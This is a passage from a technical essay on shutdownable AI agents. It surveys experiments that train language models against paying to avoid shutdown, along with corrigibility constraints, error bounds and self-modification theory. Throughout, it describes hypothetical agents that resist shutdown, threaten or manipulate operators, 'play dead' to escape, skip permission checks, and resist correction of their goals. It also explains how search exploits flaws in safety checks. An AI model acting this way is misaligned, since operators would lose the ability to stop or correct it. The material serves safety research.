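where a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding at first. The other factor penalises repetition. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has made four long runs has its reward multiplied by 0.81 if the fifth is long too and by about 1.23 if it is short. Because it cannot remember its earlier choices, the best it can do is choose at random.

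The researchers trained reinforcement learners on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. They scored neutrality by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the lengths, on a scale where an even split between two lengths scores 1. The agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, about what an agent would score by choosing one of two lengths a little under 80% of the time. Usefulness, the share of the available coins an agent collected given its chosen length, was 0.74 with PPO and 0.75 with A2C. These scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents trained with ordinary rewards, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting. A language model trained on 400 written versions of the task scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness.

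These tests concern choices between definite lengths. A revised version of the paper, *Towards shutdownable agents*, also tests the choice that matters for resisting shutdown. The researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on prompts with definite lengths, then gave them 500 prompts in which they could make a longer run more likely. Doing so lowered the score at every length but raised the expected score, as disabling the button does in the cataloguing example when forecasts are correct.

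| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of paying | 62% | 30% |
| Llama: average probability of paying | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen: share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama: share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 53% | 0% |

The models' neutrality therefore partly carried over to a kind of choice they had not been trained on. A system that always picks its most likely option would almost never pay, but with Qwen, one that samples from its probabilities would still pay in nearly a third of cases. In an earlier experiment, training reduced how often a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to gain time, from 91% to 47%.

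In controls where influencing shutdown was better at every length, the trained Qwen model favoured it, as Neutrality requires. An agent that wrongly expects a small gain from disabling its shutdown button believes it is in this situation, so following the rule more faithfully makes it act on the error more reliably. The trained Llama model remained reluctant to influence shutdown even in these controls. The researchers count this as overgeneralising, but the same reluctance could protect people from an agent with a false forecast. The prompts described the outcomes of each option, so the experiments did not test how well the models forecast those outcomes themselves.

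### The cost in performance

Thorstad argues that POST training imposes a high safety tax, meaning a loss of performance accepted for safety. In a grid where a longer run gives access to more coins, an ordinary agent chooses the longer run, while a neutral one chooses it only half the time. If the short run yields 2 coins and the long run 4, the neutral agent averages 3. If the long run yields 100, it averages 51. With two possible lengths, the loss is always less than half of the better run's yield, but the number of coins lost has no upper limit. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

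Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection with the example of a driver who refuses to pay for protection of a parked car. The driver makes a mistake because he would rather pay and keep his windscreen than save the money and lose the windscreen. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it is not failing to get something it wants.

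This defends the agent's consistency, but the people who use it may still prefer the longer run. An agent in the wider world would follow Neutrality+ instead of choosing a length at random, but that doesn't help either. The neutral cataloguing agent expects 110 cards, while the ordinary maximiser expects 188. If the library wants to shut the agent down, it gives up 78 cards to be able to do so. But if the shutdown would come from a forgotten script that nobody wants to run, the library loses those cards for nothing unless someone notices in time. The threat of shutdown also fails to deter a neutral agent. If skipping a permission check would gain it five cards at either length, it will skip the check even when it correctly predicts that people will shut it down for doing so.

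Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Training agents for Neutrality and measuring their performance without adjusting for length would answer Thorstad, but the revised paper leaves that experiment to future work.

### Agents that want to be shut down

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) and Goldstein and Robinson (2025) suggest giving the agent the goal of shutting itself down, with useful work as a means to that end. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises the 2016 model, in which every state brings a negative reward except shutdown, which brings zero. An agent that knows its environment therefore shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

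To avoid resisting shutdown, this agent needs to recognise correctly what will shut it down. If it mistook the off button for a restart button, it could have a reason to keep people away from the button. To be useful, it also has to depend on people to shut it down, so it must predict how they will respond to what it does. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step it runs, the job takes ten steps, and it expects that threatening its operators would make them press the button after three. It then expects −3 from the threat and −10 from the job, so it threatens them. Its safety therefore depends on it expecting the job to be the quickest way to get people to shut it down.

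## Making obedience a constraint on the agent's plans

Compensation, uncertainty and neutrality all target the agent's reasons for resisting shutdown. Designers could instead forbid every plan under which shutdown might fail, and let the agent choose the remaining plan with the most reward. Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that does this, based on three conditions.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

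The first two conditions, obedience and vigilance, are familiar from the discussion of outcome guarantees. As there, H = 0 is a shutdown request and S = 0 a complete shutdown, including anything the agent has built. U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral outcome. Write U₀ for the utility the human would get if the agent shut down, and x for what the human knows when deciding whether to request it. The conditions are:

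- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent stops if told to. To know this in advance, one has to predict whether the agent and everything it has built will stop.
- Vigilance: if E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], then H = 0. The human requests shutdown whenever it is needed. This takes a forecast of what the human will notice and conclude.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Stopping does no harm on average. This takes a forecast of what the world will look like after a halt.

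Together, vigilance, obedience and caution imply that the human does not lose in expectation. If continuing is worse than stopping given what the human knows, x, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent stops, so the human's expected utility is E[U₀ | x]. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, so the human's expected utility is at least E[U₀ | x] whether or not they request shutdown. Averaging over everything the human might know gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀]. Caution ensures that E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0 as well.

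Suppose an agent balances an electricity network. Its work is worth 10 on 80% of days and −50 on the other 20%, when it does damage. The average is −2. A halt is worth 0 because the operators can take over by hand. If they recognise every bad day and stop the agent, the average rises to 8.

Vigilant operators don't have to recognise every bad day. If a warning light comes on for half of the bad days, letting the agent run when the light is off is worth about 3.3 on average, so vigilant operators let it run. If the light comes on for only a tenth of the bad days, running the agent without a warning is worth about −1 on average, so vigilant operators stop it every day. In that case, operators who overrate the light will let the agent run when the light is off and take the average loss.

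Caution stops an obedient agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose the agent has let the manual controls decay, so that a halt is now worth −60. Operators who understand this will not request one even on a bad day, when continuing is worth −50. The average is then back at −2, even though the agent is obedient and the operators are vigilant.

Because of the "do" in the first condition, full obedience covers requests that nobody expects, so it doesn't depend on predicting when people will ask. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, which requires only that the agent never actually disobeys. If an agent's model gives zero probability to a stop request at night, then under that model the agent could ignore such a request and still meet the weaker version. Under Carey and Everitt's assumptions, utility indifference guarantees only the weaker version.

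An agent could also judge for itself when to stop. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. It stops whenever the user would want it to, but only because it knows exactly how the manipulation affects the request. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, but makes the same requests as before, the chatbot's behaviour is worth −1 to them, while shutting it down would be worth 0.

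### Choosing the best plan that passes

The algorithm considers every policy, meaning every complete plan for how to act in each situation. It picks the one that maximises E[R] subject to

P(the human is vigilant) = 1, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1 and E[U₀] ≥ 0.

R is the reward that designers set for the task, and it may be flawed. If at least one policy meets the constraints, the algorithm returns one that does. This follows from the definitions.

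Unlike compensated and neutral agents, this agent has a reason to protect its stop route, because no amount of reward can make up for breaking a constraint. For example, the network agent assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that its stop command uses an old relay. Under its own model, it would have only a 95% chance of stopping on request if it reconfigured the relay. The algorithm therefore rules out reconfiguring the relay, at least until the agent has inspected it.

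But the algorithm takes the probabilities as inputs, and it needs them for every policy the agent might choose. If the agent's model leaves out the relay, the algorithm calculates a 100% chance of stopping and accepts the plan, although the plan is safe only in the model. Caution can fail in the same way. If the model wrongly predicts that operators can still run the electricity network by hand, they may discover the error only after the agent halts.

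Requiring a probability of exactly 1 makes the problem worse. Cables break and power supplies fail, so an accurate model would predict some chance of the agent not stopping under every plan, and no plan would pass. In practice, the only plans to pass would be those for which the model omits every way the shutdown could fail. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the requirement is strict and leave open how close to 1 would be safe enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* still assumes vigilance but allows for some error elsewhere.

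Another difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Designers who had that function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for shutdown requests. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes. To help people stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, or designers could train the agent to explain the plan's consequences. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could promote caution. Each substitute depends on further forecasts, such as whether a debate will expose a serious flaw in the plan.

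Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, writes that the field still needs a theory of how to assure vigilance, and in particular how to give an agent an incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know. He adds that even if an agent knows how its actions affect the world, this knowledge may be spread over millions of neural network weights, where designers cannot easily read it.

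### How search finds the errors

Even rare errors in the inputs can make the agent very likely to choose an unsafe plan. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 unsafe plans, each with an independent 1% chance of passing the constraints by mistake. Suppose also that each scores higher on the agent's objective than any safe plan, perhaps because it saves the work of keeping the stop route open. The chance that none passes is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so at least one passes with probability above 0.9999. The agent picks the highest-scoring plan that passes, so it almost always carries out an unsafe plan, even though the check correctly rejects about 99% of them.

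If the agent considered only ten unsafe plans, the chance of picking one would be about 10%. With 1,000 such plans, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 to bring that chance down to 1%.

These figures are based on the assumption that the errors are independent. If all 1,000 plans depended on a single fact, such as the route of the stop command, the chance of a mistake would stay at 1% however many plans the agent considered. Real plans depend on some of the same facts but not all, so the risk is probably between 1% and the figure for independent errors.

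A similar effect applies to forecasts of a plan's payoff. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, applies a known result called the optimizer's curse. Even if a model's errors average out to zero for each option, it overestimates, on average, the option it selects as best. Suppose two plans are each worth 10, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The agent picks a plan that looks worth 12 unless both estimates are too low, so its choice looks worth 11 on average. With ten such plans, its choice looks worth almost 12 on average.

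This kind of selection is why Holtman warns that an agent will exploit the weak parts of its world model. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that optimising against a learned world model can favour unfamiliar inputs for which the predictions are wrongly optimistic. A model that errs on 1% of ordinary plans may therefore err much more often on the plans that a search finds.

A more accurate model helps, but some errors will remain. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers agents that can vary the probabilities of their actions continuously. It proves that a world model either ranks all their policies in the true order or reverses at least one pair, leaving aside cases where every policy is equally good. This remains true if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best. The misranked policies may be almost equally good, and the paper derives a planning horizon, shorter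 for less accurate models, within which large misrankings cannot occur.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measures the effects of harder search in simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot arm must open a drawer. The planner starts from a plan learned from demonstrations, generates 256 random variations and rates them with a score learned from comparisons between pairs of video clips. Gentle search averages over many variations, while hard search concentrates on the highest-rated ones.

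With a score learned from 300 human comparisons, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs under gentle search and in none under hard search, even though the score agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing. Another score, learned from 500 simulated comparisons, agreed with 88% of its held-back comparisons, but its correlation with the true value of the planner's own variations was only 0.07. When the planner used the true reward instead of a learned score, hard search did better than the original plan.

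Harder search can also help. It improved the results with every learned score when the arm had to open a window, and it helped when Bakshi and Bose replaced the exact simulator with a learned model of the physics but kept the true reward. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners that used learned world models. All of them overestimated how well their plans would do, but by similar amounts, and the paper found no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimiser exploited the model more than sampling alone. The danger therefore depends on which predictions are wrong and whether the search can reach them. A learned check of whether a plan is safe seems closer to the drawer score than to a model of physics, because it too has to predict a judgement about the plan.

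### Discounting uncertain predictions

Holtman's remedy is the discount for very uncertain predictions, in addition to his correction layer. He does not specify how the agent should estimate the uncertainty or how large the discount should be.

The discount has to target errors in the model rather than chance in the world. Holtman notes that a plain utility maximiser would accept a bet that either quadruples a factory's output or reduces it to zero, given a 25.0001% chance of winning. The agent may know these odds exactly, so a penalty for unpredictable outcomes would discourage the bet even though the model is accurate. The same penalty would not discourage a plan that the model wrongly predicts is certain to be safe.

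In the constrained algorithm, the discount would also have to apply to the constraints. If it only reduced a plan's reward, an unsafe plan worth 100 would still beat a safe one worth 10 unless the discount was more than 90. Designers could instead subtract a safety margin from the predicted chance of stopping. They would then have to set the threshold below 1, because no plan with any uncertainty could reach 1 after the subtraction.

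A discount that catches most errors may not be enough. If it caught nine in ten of the wrongly approved plans in the earlier example, each unsafe plan would have a 0.1% chance of passing, and there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes. Catching 99 in 100 would reduce that chance to about 10%.

Bakshi and Bose tested a discount of this kind. They trained five scores on the same comparisons and rated each variation by the average score minus one standard deviation, which penalized variations on which the scores differed. With simulated comparisons, this raised the success rate under hard search from 11 of 20 runs to 10 of 10. With human comparisons, the arm opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. The five scores had learned from the same data and shared many of its mistakes, so the spread between them understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. An agent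 that judges its uncertainty by comparing several world models trained on the same records would have the same problem.

Testing the score on the planner's own variations was more reliable. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of variations by true value, measured how often the score agreed, and let the planner search only as hard as this agreement justified. With the score learned from human comparisons, the planner stopped searching, and the arm opened the drawer in all 50 runs. But a real robot has no access to the true values. When the person who had made the original comparisons ranked the pairs instead, the arm succeeded in only 5 of 10 runs. It succeeded in all 10 when a second person ranked the pairs, and also when the first person's rankings were corrected for the many pairs they had called ties.

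*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) similarly proposes a certificate for planning with a world model. The certificate can fail because the model's error is too large or because the planner moves too far from the training data. Operators would need to test shutdown on the plans that the agent's search favours, since success on ordinary plans is weak evidence that shutdown will work on those.

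Operators could also submit the agent's chosen plan to a second check that the search does not use. Suppose this check wrongly approves 1% of unsafe plans, independently of the first. If the operators halt the agent after one rejection, an unsafe plan goes ahead about 1% of the time. If they let the agent submit its next-best plan after each rejection, the chance rises to about 10%, because the agent is now searching for a plan that passes both checks.

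## How fast a guarantee weakens as errors grow

No real agent is certain to stop when told to, so designers need to know how quickly the chance of failure rises with the agent's errors. Aran Nayebi derives a formula for this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna study what happens when an agent that shuts down in one environment moves to a slightly different one in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*.

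### Five ranked utilities

Nayebi's agent plays the off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, where each side may know something the other does not, and it can send the human messages. Five utility functions score each round:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: minus any change the agent predicts in the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
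4. Low impact: minus the average change the agent predicts in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works.
5. The task: between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five terms. The weights, α₁ to α₅, decrease down the list by enough that doing better on the task can never make up for acting alone, lying or causing a side effect.

The agent gains utility from the act of waiting, so it waits whether or not it expects the human to know better. This means it defers even to a human who makes many mistakes, and in the file-deletion game it would ask before running any code.

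Three safety margins measure the gaps:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ is the least the agent gains by waiting instead of acting alone or switching itself off.
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ is the least it gains by telling the truth instead of lying.
- Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅ is the least it gains by avoiding a side effect, where c is the size of the smallest side effect that counts.

If B and c are both 1, for example, weights of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 1 give margins of 4, 4 and 2.

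### From errors to a chance of failure

The formula has two kinds of error. The control error is how much true utility the agent loses, on average, by not following the best policy. The model error is the largest difference, in any possible history, between the true utility function and the one the agent has learned. The agent fails if it acts alone, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect. For one round,

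P(failure) ≤ C · (control error + 4 · model error), where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

If both errors are 0.01 and every margin is at least 1, C is at most 3, so the chance of failure is at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. With margins of 10, the chance of failure is at most 0.015.

The proof first bounds the probability P that the agent fails to wait. The agent could gain at least P · Δ₁ by waiting instead. This gain can't exceed the control error, so P is at most the control error divided by Δ₁. The same argument works for lies and side effects, and adding the three bounds gives C.

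This shorter argument doesn't need the model error, because the control error already includes any utility the agent loses by pursuing the wrong function. Nayebi's proof uses the learned function as an intermediate step, which makes the bound valid but looser than necessary. In practice, designers can usually measure only the agent's performance on the learned function. If the agent scores 0.01 below the best policy on that function, and the function is off by up to 0.01, the agent's true utility can be up to 0.03 below the best achievable. With C = 3, the chance of failure is then at most 0.09.

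Multiplying every weight by 10 does not improve the bound, because it multiplies both the margins and the two errors by 10. The bound depends on the size of the errors relative to the margins. With weights of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 1, C is 1. If the agent's estimate of each of the five utilities is off by up to 0.01, the weighted sum can be off by 0.27. The published formula then gives a bound of 4 × 0.27 = 1.08, even if the control error is zero. Since no probability exceeds 1, this guarantees nothing. The shorter argument gives a bound of 0.54.

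A small chance of failure can also outweigh the benefits of the agent's work. Suppose a round without failure is worth 1 to the human on average and a failure could lose them 10. With a 0.15 chance of failure, the expected value could be as low as 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65. The chance of failure would have to be at most 1 in 11 to guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average. This calculation also relies on Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions.

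### Forecasts the formula leaves out

Neither of the two errors is an error in the world model. A false forecast raises the control error if it leads the agent to a worse choice. A false forecast about the off switch may not raise it, because the second and fourth utilities depend on changes the agent predicts.

Suppose the network agent proposes to reconfigure its relay and waits for an answer. The operator, who has also forgotten what the relay does, approves, and the stop command can no longer get through. The round still counts as a success because the agent waited, told no lies and predicted no effect on the switch.

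The February 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* changes the comparison behind these two utilities. The agent now compares what it expects after acting with what it would expect after doing nothing, so it isn't penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate what would happen if the agent did nothing. But the forecast for the action itself would still come from the agent's beliefs, which leave out the relay. Nayebi also writes there that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and that researchers still need methods for learning the five utilities.

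### Several rounds

Over T rounds, the bound becomes

P(failure) ≤ C′ · (control error + 4 · model error / (1 − γ)) · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

Here γ is the discount factor, so utility one round later counts γ times as much. C′ is like C, except that each margin is first reduced by ε₀ = 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest utility a single round can have. The reduction is necessary because the agent's gains in later rounds might make up for failing now.

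The last factor grows quickly because the agent discounts later failures too. With γ = 0.05, the agent gives a failure in the third round only 1/400 as much weight as one in the first, so an agent with a small control error could still fail often in later rounds. With errors of 0.01 and C′ = 3, the bound is about 0.16 for one round but 3.3 for two. For the bound to guarantee a chance of failure below 5% over ten rounds, the combined error would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

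A larger γ would slow this growth, but every margin has to exceed ε₀. Nayebi puts the upper limit on γ at 1/3 when c is 1, but the order of the weights requires γ < 1/9. Δ₃ is at most α₄, and M is more than 4α₄ because three other weights are larger than α₄, so Δ₃ can exceed ε₀ only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1. An agent with such a low γ values utility ten rounds away at less than a billionth of utility now, so it would be of little use for long tasks.

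Nayebi proposes capping the rewards to allow a larger γ. But if the same cap b applies in every round, no margin can exceed 2b, while ε₀ is at least 2b once γ reaches 1/2.

The theorem's other two results are also weak. One limits the chance that people lose control, measured on a scale from 0 (full control) to 1 (none). Even for an agent that never fails, the chance of passing 0.9 within ten rounds is at most exp(−0.9²/20), or about 96%. The other is a lower limit on how much people benefit compared with shutting the agent down immediately. This limit is never above zero, and it reaches zero only if there are no errors and every round has the maximum value.

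The theorem allows the agent to create subagents only if they inherit the five utilities exactly. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker has altered, whether that agent will ever misbehave.

### Worst-case and average error

Nayebi's abstract describes the learned utilities as having a small mean-squared error, which is an average. But the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any possible history, which is much harder to achieve.

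Suppose the shutdown button matters in one step out of 10,000, and an agent's learned utility is off by 1 in those steps and right everywhere else. Its average error and mean-squared error are both 0.0001. Putting 0.0001 into the one-round formula with C = 3 and no control error gives a chance of failure of 0.0012. But the largest error is 1, for which the formula gives 12. Since this is above 1, it guarantees nothing. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem, since a random sample of 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing no step in which the button matters. Testers can deliberately include such steps only if they know which ones they are.

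The same difficulty affects the world model. The simulation lemma, a standard result, gives an upper limit on how far an agent with a wrong model can misjudge a plan's total reward. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this limit depends on the model's largest error in any state and grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead matter to the agent.

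Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, the horizon is 100 steps, and the model's prediction has at most a 1% chance of being wrong at each step. The standard limit on the error in predicted total reward is then 99, out of a maximum possible reward of 100. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), Lobel and Parr prove the tightest possible limit, which is about 50 in this example. It grows more slowly than the per-step error because once a prediction has gone completely wrong, further mistakes can't make it worse. The agent's control error could be up to twice this limit if it overrates the plan it chooses and underrates the best one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that better guarantees will have to come from training models differently, since a better proof can't improve the limit.

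A second version of the lemma uses the average error on the training data instead of the largest error, but adds a term for how much the agent's policy differs from the one that collected the data. This term can be large if the agent's search favours plans that affect the button. If the agent reaches the steps involving the button 100 times as often as the data-collecting policy did, its average error rises from 0.0001 to 0.01.

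### Moving to a similar environment

Designers may also be wrong about where the agent will run. Gunter and colleagues consider an agent that shuts down in a known environment, such as a test, and is later deployed in a similar one. Shutdown means entering one of a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

Their first theorem concerns near-optimal policies, whose expected reward from every state is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Suppose all such policies take at most N steps on average to shut down. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, all policies within ε/2 of the best take at most N + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state there too closely resembles a safe one. Two states are similar if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to similar states. Two environments are similar if each state in one has a close match in the other.

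The theorem guarantees that some amount of change is harmless, but Gunter and colleagues warn that this amount may be extremely small. For example, an agent that shuts down with probability 0.1 at each step takes 10 steps on average to shut down. If the probability drops to 0.091, the average is still below 11. But for an agent that takes 1,000 steps on average, a drop from 0.001 to 0.000999 is enough to add a step.

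Checking the similarity of two environments also takes a lot of computation. By the paper's worst-case formula, comparing two environments with 1,000 states and ten actions each would take on the order of 10¹⁷ operations, and real environments have far more states.

The theorem also guarantees much less than obedience. An agent can resist shutdown for a while and still satisfy the theorem, as long as it eventually stops. Any environment meets the paper's definition of safety if the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step, even though the agent would then run for up to a million steps on average.

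### Playing dead

Without the condition on states that resemble shutdown, even an arbitrarily small change can remove the guarantee. Gunter and colleagues prove this by adding a single state to an environment and sending every action that used to lead to shutdown there instead. In that state, the agent can choose an action that gives it a tiny reward, q, and, with probability q, lets it leave and earn more. They call this playing dead and compare it to behaviour researchers have seen in simulated organisms.

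Suppose q is 0.001 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the distance between the new state and real shutdown is less than 0.01. If the agent keeps choosing the escape action, it leaves the new state after 1,000 steps on average, so someone who watches it for 100 steps has about a 90% chance of not seeing it leave. Near-optimal policies never shut down in this environment, even when a smaller q brings the two environments closer together.

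Something similar can happen without the agent planning it. On a server that automatically restarts stopped programs, a halted agent looks the same as one that has shut down for good, until the server restarts it. Designers who want to use the theorem have to rule out such states in the environment where the agent will run, which may be the one they know less well.

### Reward earned and reward expected

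In this theorem, a near-optimal policy is one that actually earns nearly the best possible reward. An agent with false beliefs can choose the plan it predicts will earn the most and still earn much less.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it shuts down, and its off switch is five steps away, so its best possible total is −5. The agent wrongly believes that a nearer switch also works, and spends 20 steps pressing that one before it goes to the real switch, ending up with about −25. If the tolerance is 2, the theorem doesn't cover this agent, so it sets no limit on how long the agent may take to shut down. Since a policy has to be near-optimal from every state, one false belief about a single state is enough to exclude the agent if it loses many points as a result, but false beliefs that barely lower its total don't exclude it.

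Gunter and colleagues suggest a way to include agents that are unsure how their environment works. If an agent doesn't know whether an action succeeds with probability 0.5 or 0.6, designers can model two copies of the environment, one for each value, and treat the agent as unsure which copy it is in. This works only if the real environment is among the copies, so it doesn't help an agent with a misspecified model.

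### Policies that stay fixed

The second theorem applies to a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, whether or not that policy earns much reward. Using it doesn't require knowing what the agent believes, because the effects of any false beliefs are already part of the behaviour that people test.

Gunter and colleagues describe each state of a language model by its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the model's input at one of its layers, together with facts about the world that the model can't see. Its actions are the pieces of text it produces. Similar inputs should have embeddings close to each other. A change in the environment then has a size:

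size = ½ · (number of states) · b · (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in the transition probabilities).

The number b limits how fast the model's output probabilities can change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability that the agent eventually shuts down falls by at most

k(1 + k) · (number of safe states) · size,

where k is roughly how many steps the agent runs before it shuts down. The probability can jump upwards after a tiny change, for example if the change opens a way out of an endless loop, but it can only fall gradually.

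Playing dead is not a counterexample to this theorem, because the theorem covers only small changes in the transition probabilities. If an action that always led to shutdown now leads to a state that merely resembles it, the absolute changes in those probabilities sum to 2, which is far too large for the theorem to apply, however similar the two states look.

Operators can estimate the original probability by running the model many times in a sandbox. If it shuts down in all of 300 runs, for instance, they can be about 95% confident that the probability is above 99%. Keeping the change small enough is harder. With one safe state, k = 10 and b = 1, the change has to be smaller than about 0.0009 to keep the drop in probability below 0.1. With 1,000 states, the embeddings could move by only about two millionths in total, even if the transition probabilities stayed the same. If k were 100, the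 limit would be about 90 times smaller.

For real language models, the known upper limits on b may be enormous. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) trained language models while limiting how much their output could change relative to a change in their input. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, the limit had to rise to 10²⁶⁴. The model may be far less sensitive than that limit allows, but designers would need to prove it to use the theorem.

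The embeddings may also move further apart as models become more capable, because a model that can tell a test from real use will probably represent the two differently, even when the requests are similar. Gunter and colleagues point out that developers can at least measure this distance directly.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) later looked for such a difference inside 35 models. Simple classifiers could tell test prompts from deployment prompts by the models' internal activity. They usually worked best in the early to middle layers, and Gunter and colleagues had suggested the middle layers as a natural source for the embeddings. But shifting this activity at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of three models, so behaviour may change much less than the theorem's worst case allows.

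*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) finds that classifiers of this kind may respond to a prompt's format instead of its context. They labelled more than 94% of deployment prompts as tests when the prompts were written like benchmark questions. Classifiers trained on data that separated format from context learned to recognise the context. The reason for the difference doesn't matter for the theorem, because a change of format also moves the embeddings.

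## Self-modification and successors the agent misjudges

People learn little from testing an agent's current policy if the agent can replace that policy. Such an agent might edit its own code, train a new version of itself or build another agent to take over some of its work. To choose well, it has to predict how the new program will behave, including whether that program will still stop when told to.

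### A planner that foresees every change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that can make any change to itself at any time. At each step it chooses an ordinary action and also the policy that will choose its next action. They compare three ways in which it might value its options:

| Agent | Policy it expects to act on later | Goal it judges the future by | Main danger |
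|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Present or new | New | Makes its goal trivial and may then care only about survival |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | New | Present | Resists changes by its designers |

In one of their examples, designers want an agent to win at chess, but a bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible utility. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement because the new function will rate everything as perfect. An ignorant agent has no preference, since it expects to play the same way whether or not it makes the change. A realistic agent predicts that it would have no reason to win after the change, and since it judges that outcome by its current goal, it leaves the function alone.

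Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs by modifying itself will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. Designers don't have to punish self-modification to get this result, so the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

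Under the theorem, the agent keeps its original goal, including any mistakes in it. If the utility function gives no weight to stopping on command, a realistic agent has no reason to keep its stop code. For example, the compensated agent would put no resources into its own shutdown function. If the designers notice a mistake and try to correct the utility function, the agent will resist. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent whose goal changes as it learns what people want may rewrite itself to stop learning, because any later change of goal is a loss by its present goal.

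The ignorant agent values a plan the same whatever modification it includes, so it would install the message-handling code that discards stop commands if this made the network even slightly faster. An agent required to choose only plans under which it stops on request would also install the code if its forecast contained the same mistake, because it would calculate its chance of stopping from the old code.

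### Four imperfect agents

A realistic agent also plans perfectly and knows its environment. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens when it falls slightly short. They define four imperfect agents:

- An ε-optimiser knows everything relevant but chooses actions worth up to ε less than the best.
- An ε-misaligned agent plans perfectly, but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step.
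- An ε-ignorant agent plans perfectly, but the probability it gives to any set of possible next observations is off by up to ε.
- An impatient agent plans perfectly but gives the future too little weight, because its discount factor γ is too low.

Each step is worth between 0 and 1, so the most value an agent can get from any step onwards is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. Tětek and colleagues measure how much of this value the agent may lose from step t onwards, after it has had t − 1 chances to modify itself.

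For the ε-optimiser, the limit on the loss at step t is ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). When the agent makes its first decision, it weights value at step t by γ^(t−1). A program that will lose ε/γ^(t−1) at that step looks only ε worse than the best one, so the agent may install it. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.03 after 100 steps and 1 after 458. After about 917 steps it reaches the maximum of 100, so the agent may lose everything. With γ = 0.9, the limit reaches its maximum of 10 after only 66 steps. Nayebi's bound for several rounds grows by the same factor for the same reason.

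An ε-optimiser that can't modify itself has to make a new choice at every step, and each choice is within 0.01 of the best. If it can modify itself, it may hand its later decisions to a program that does not meet this standard.

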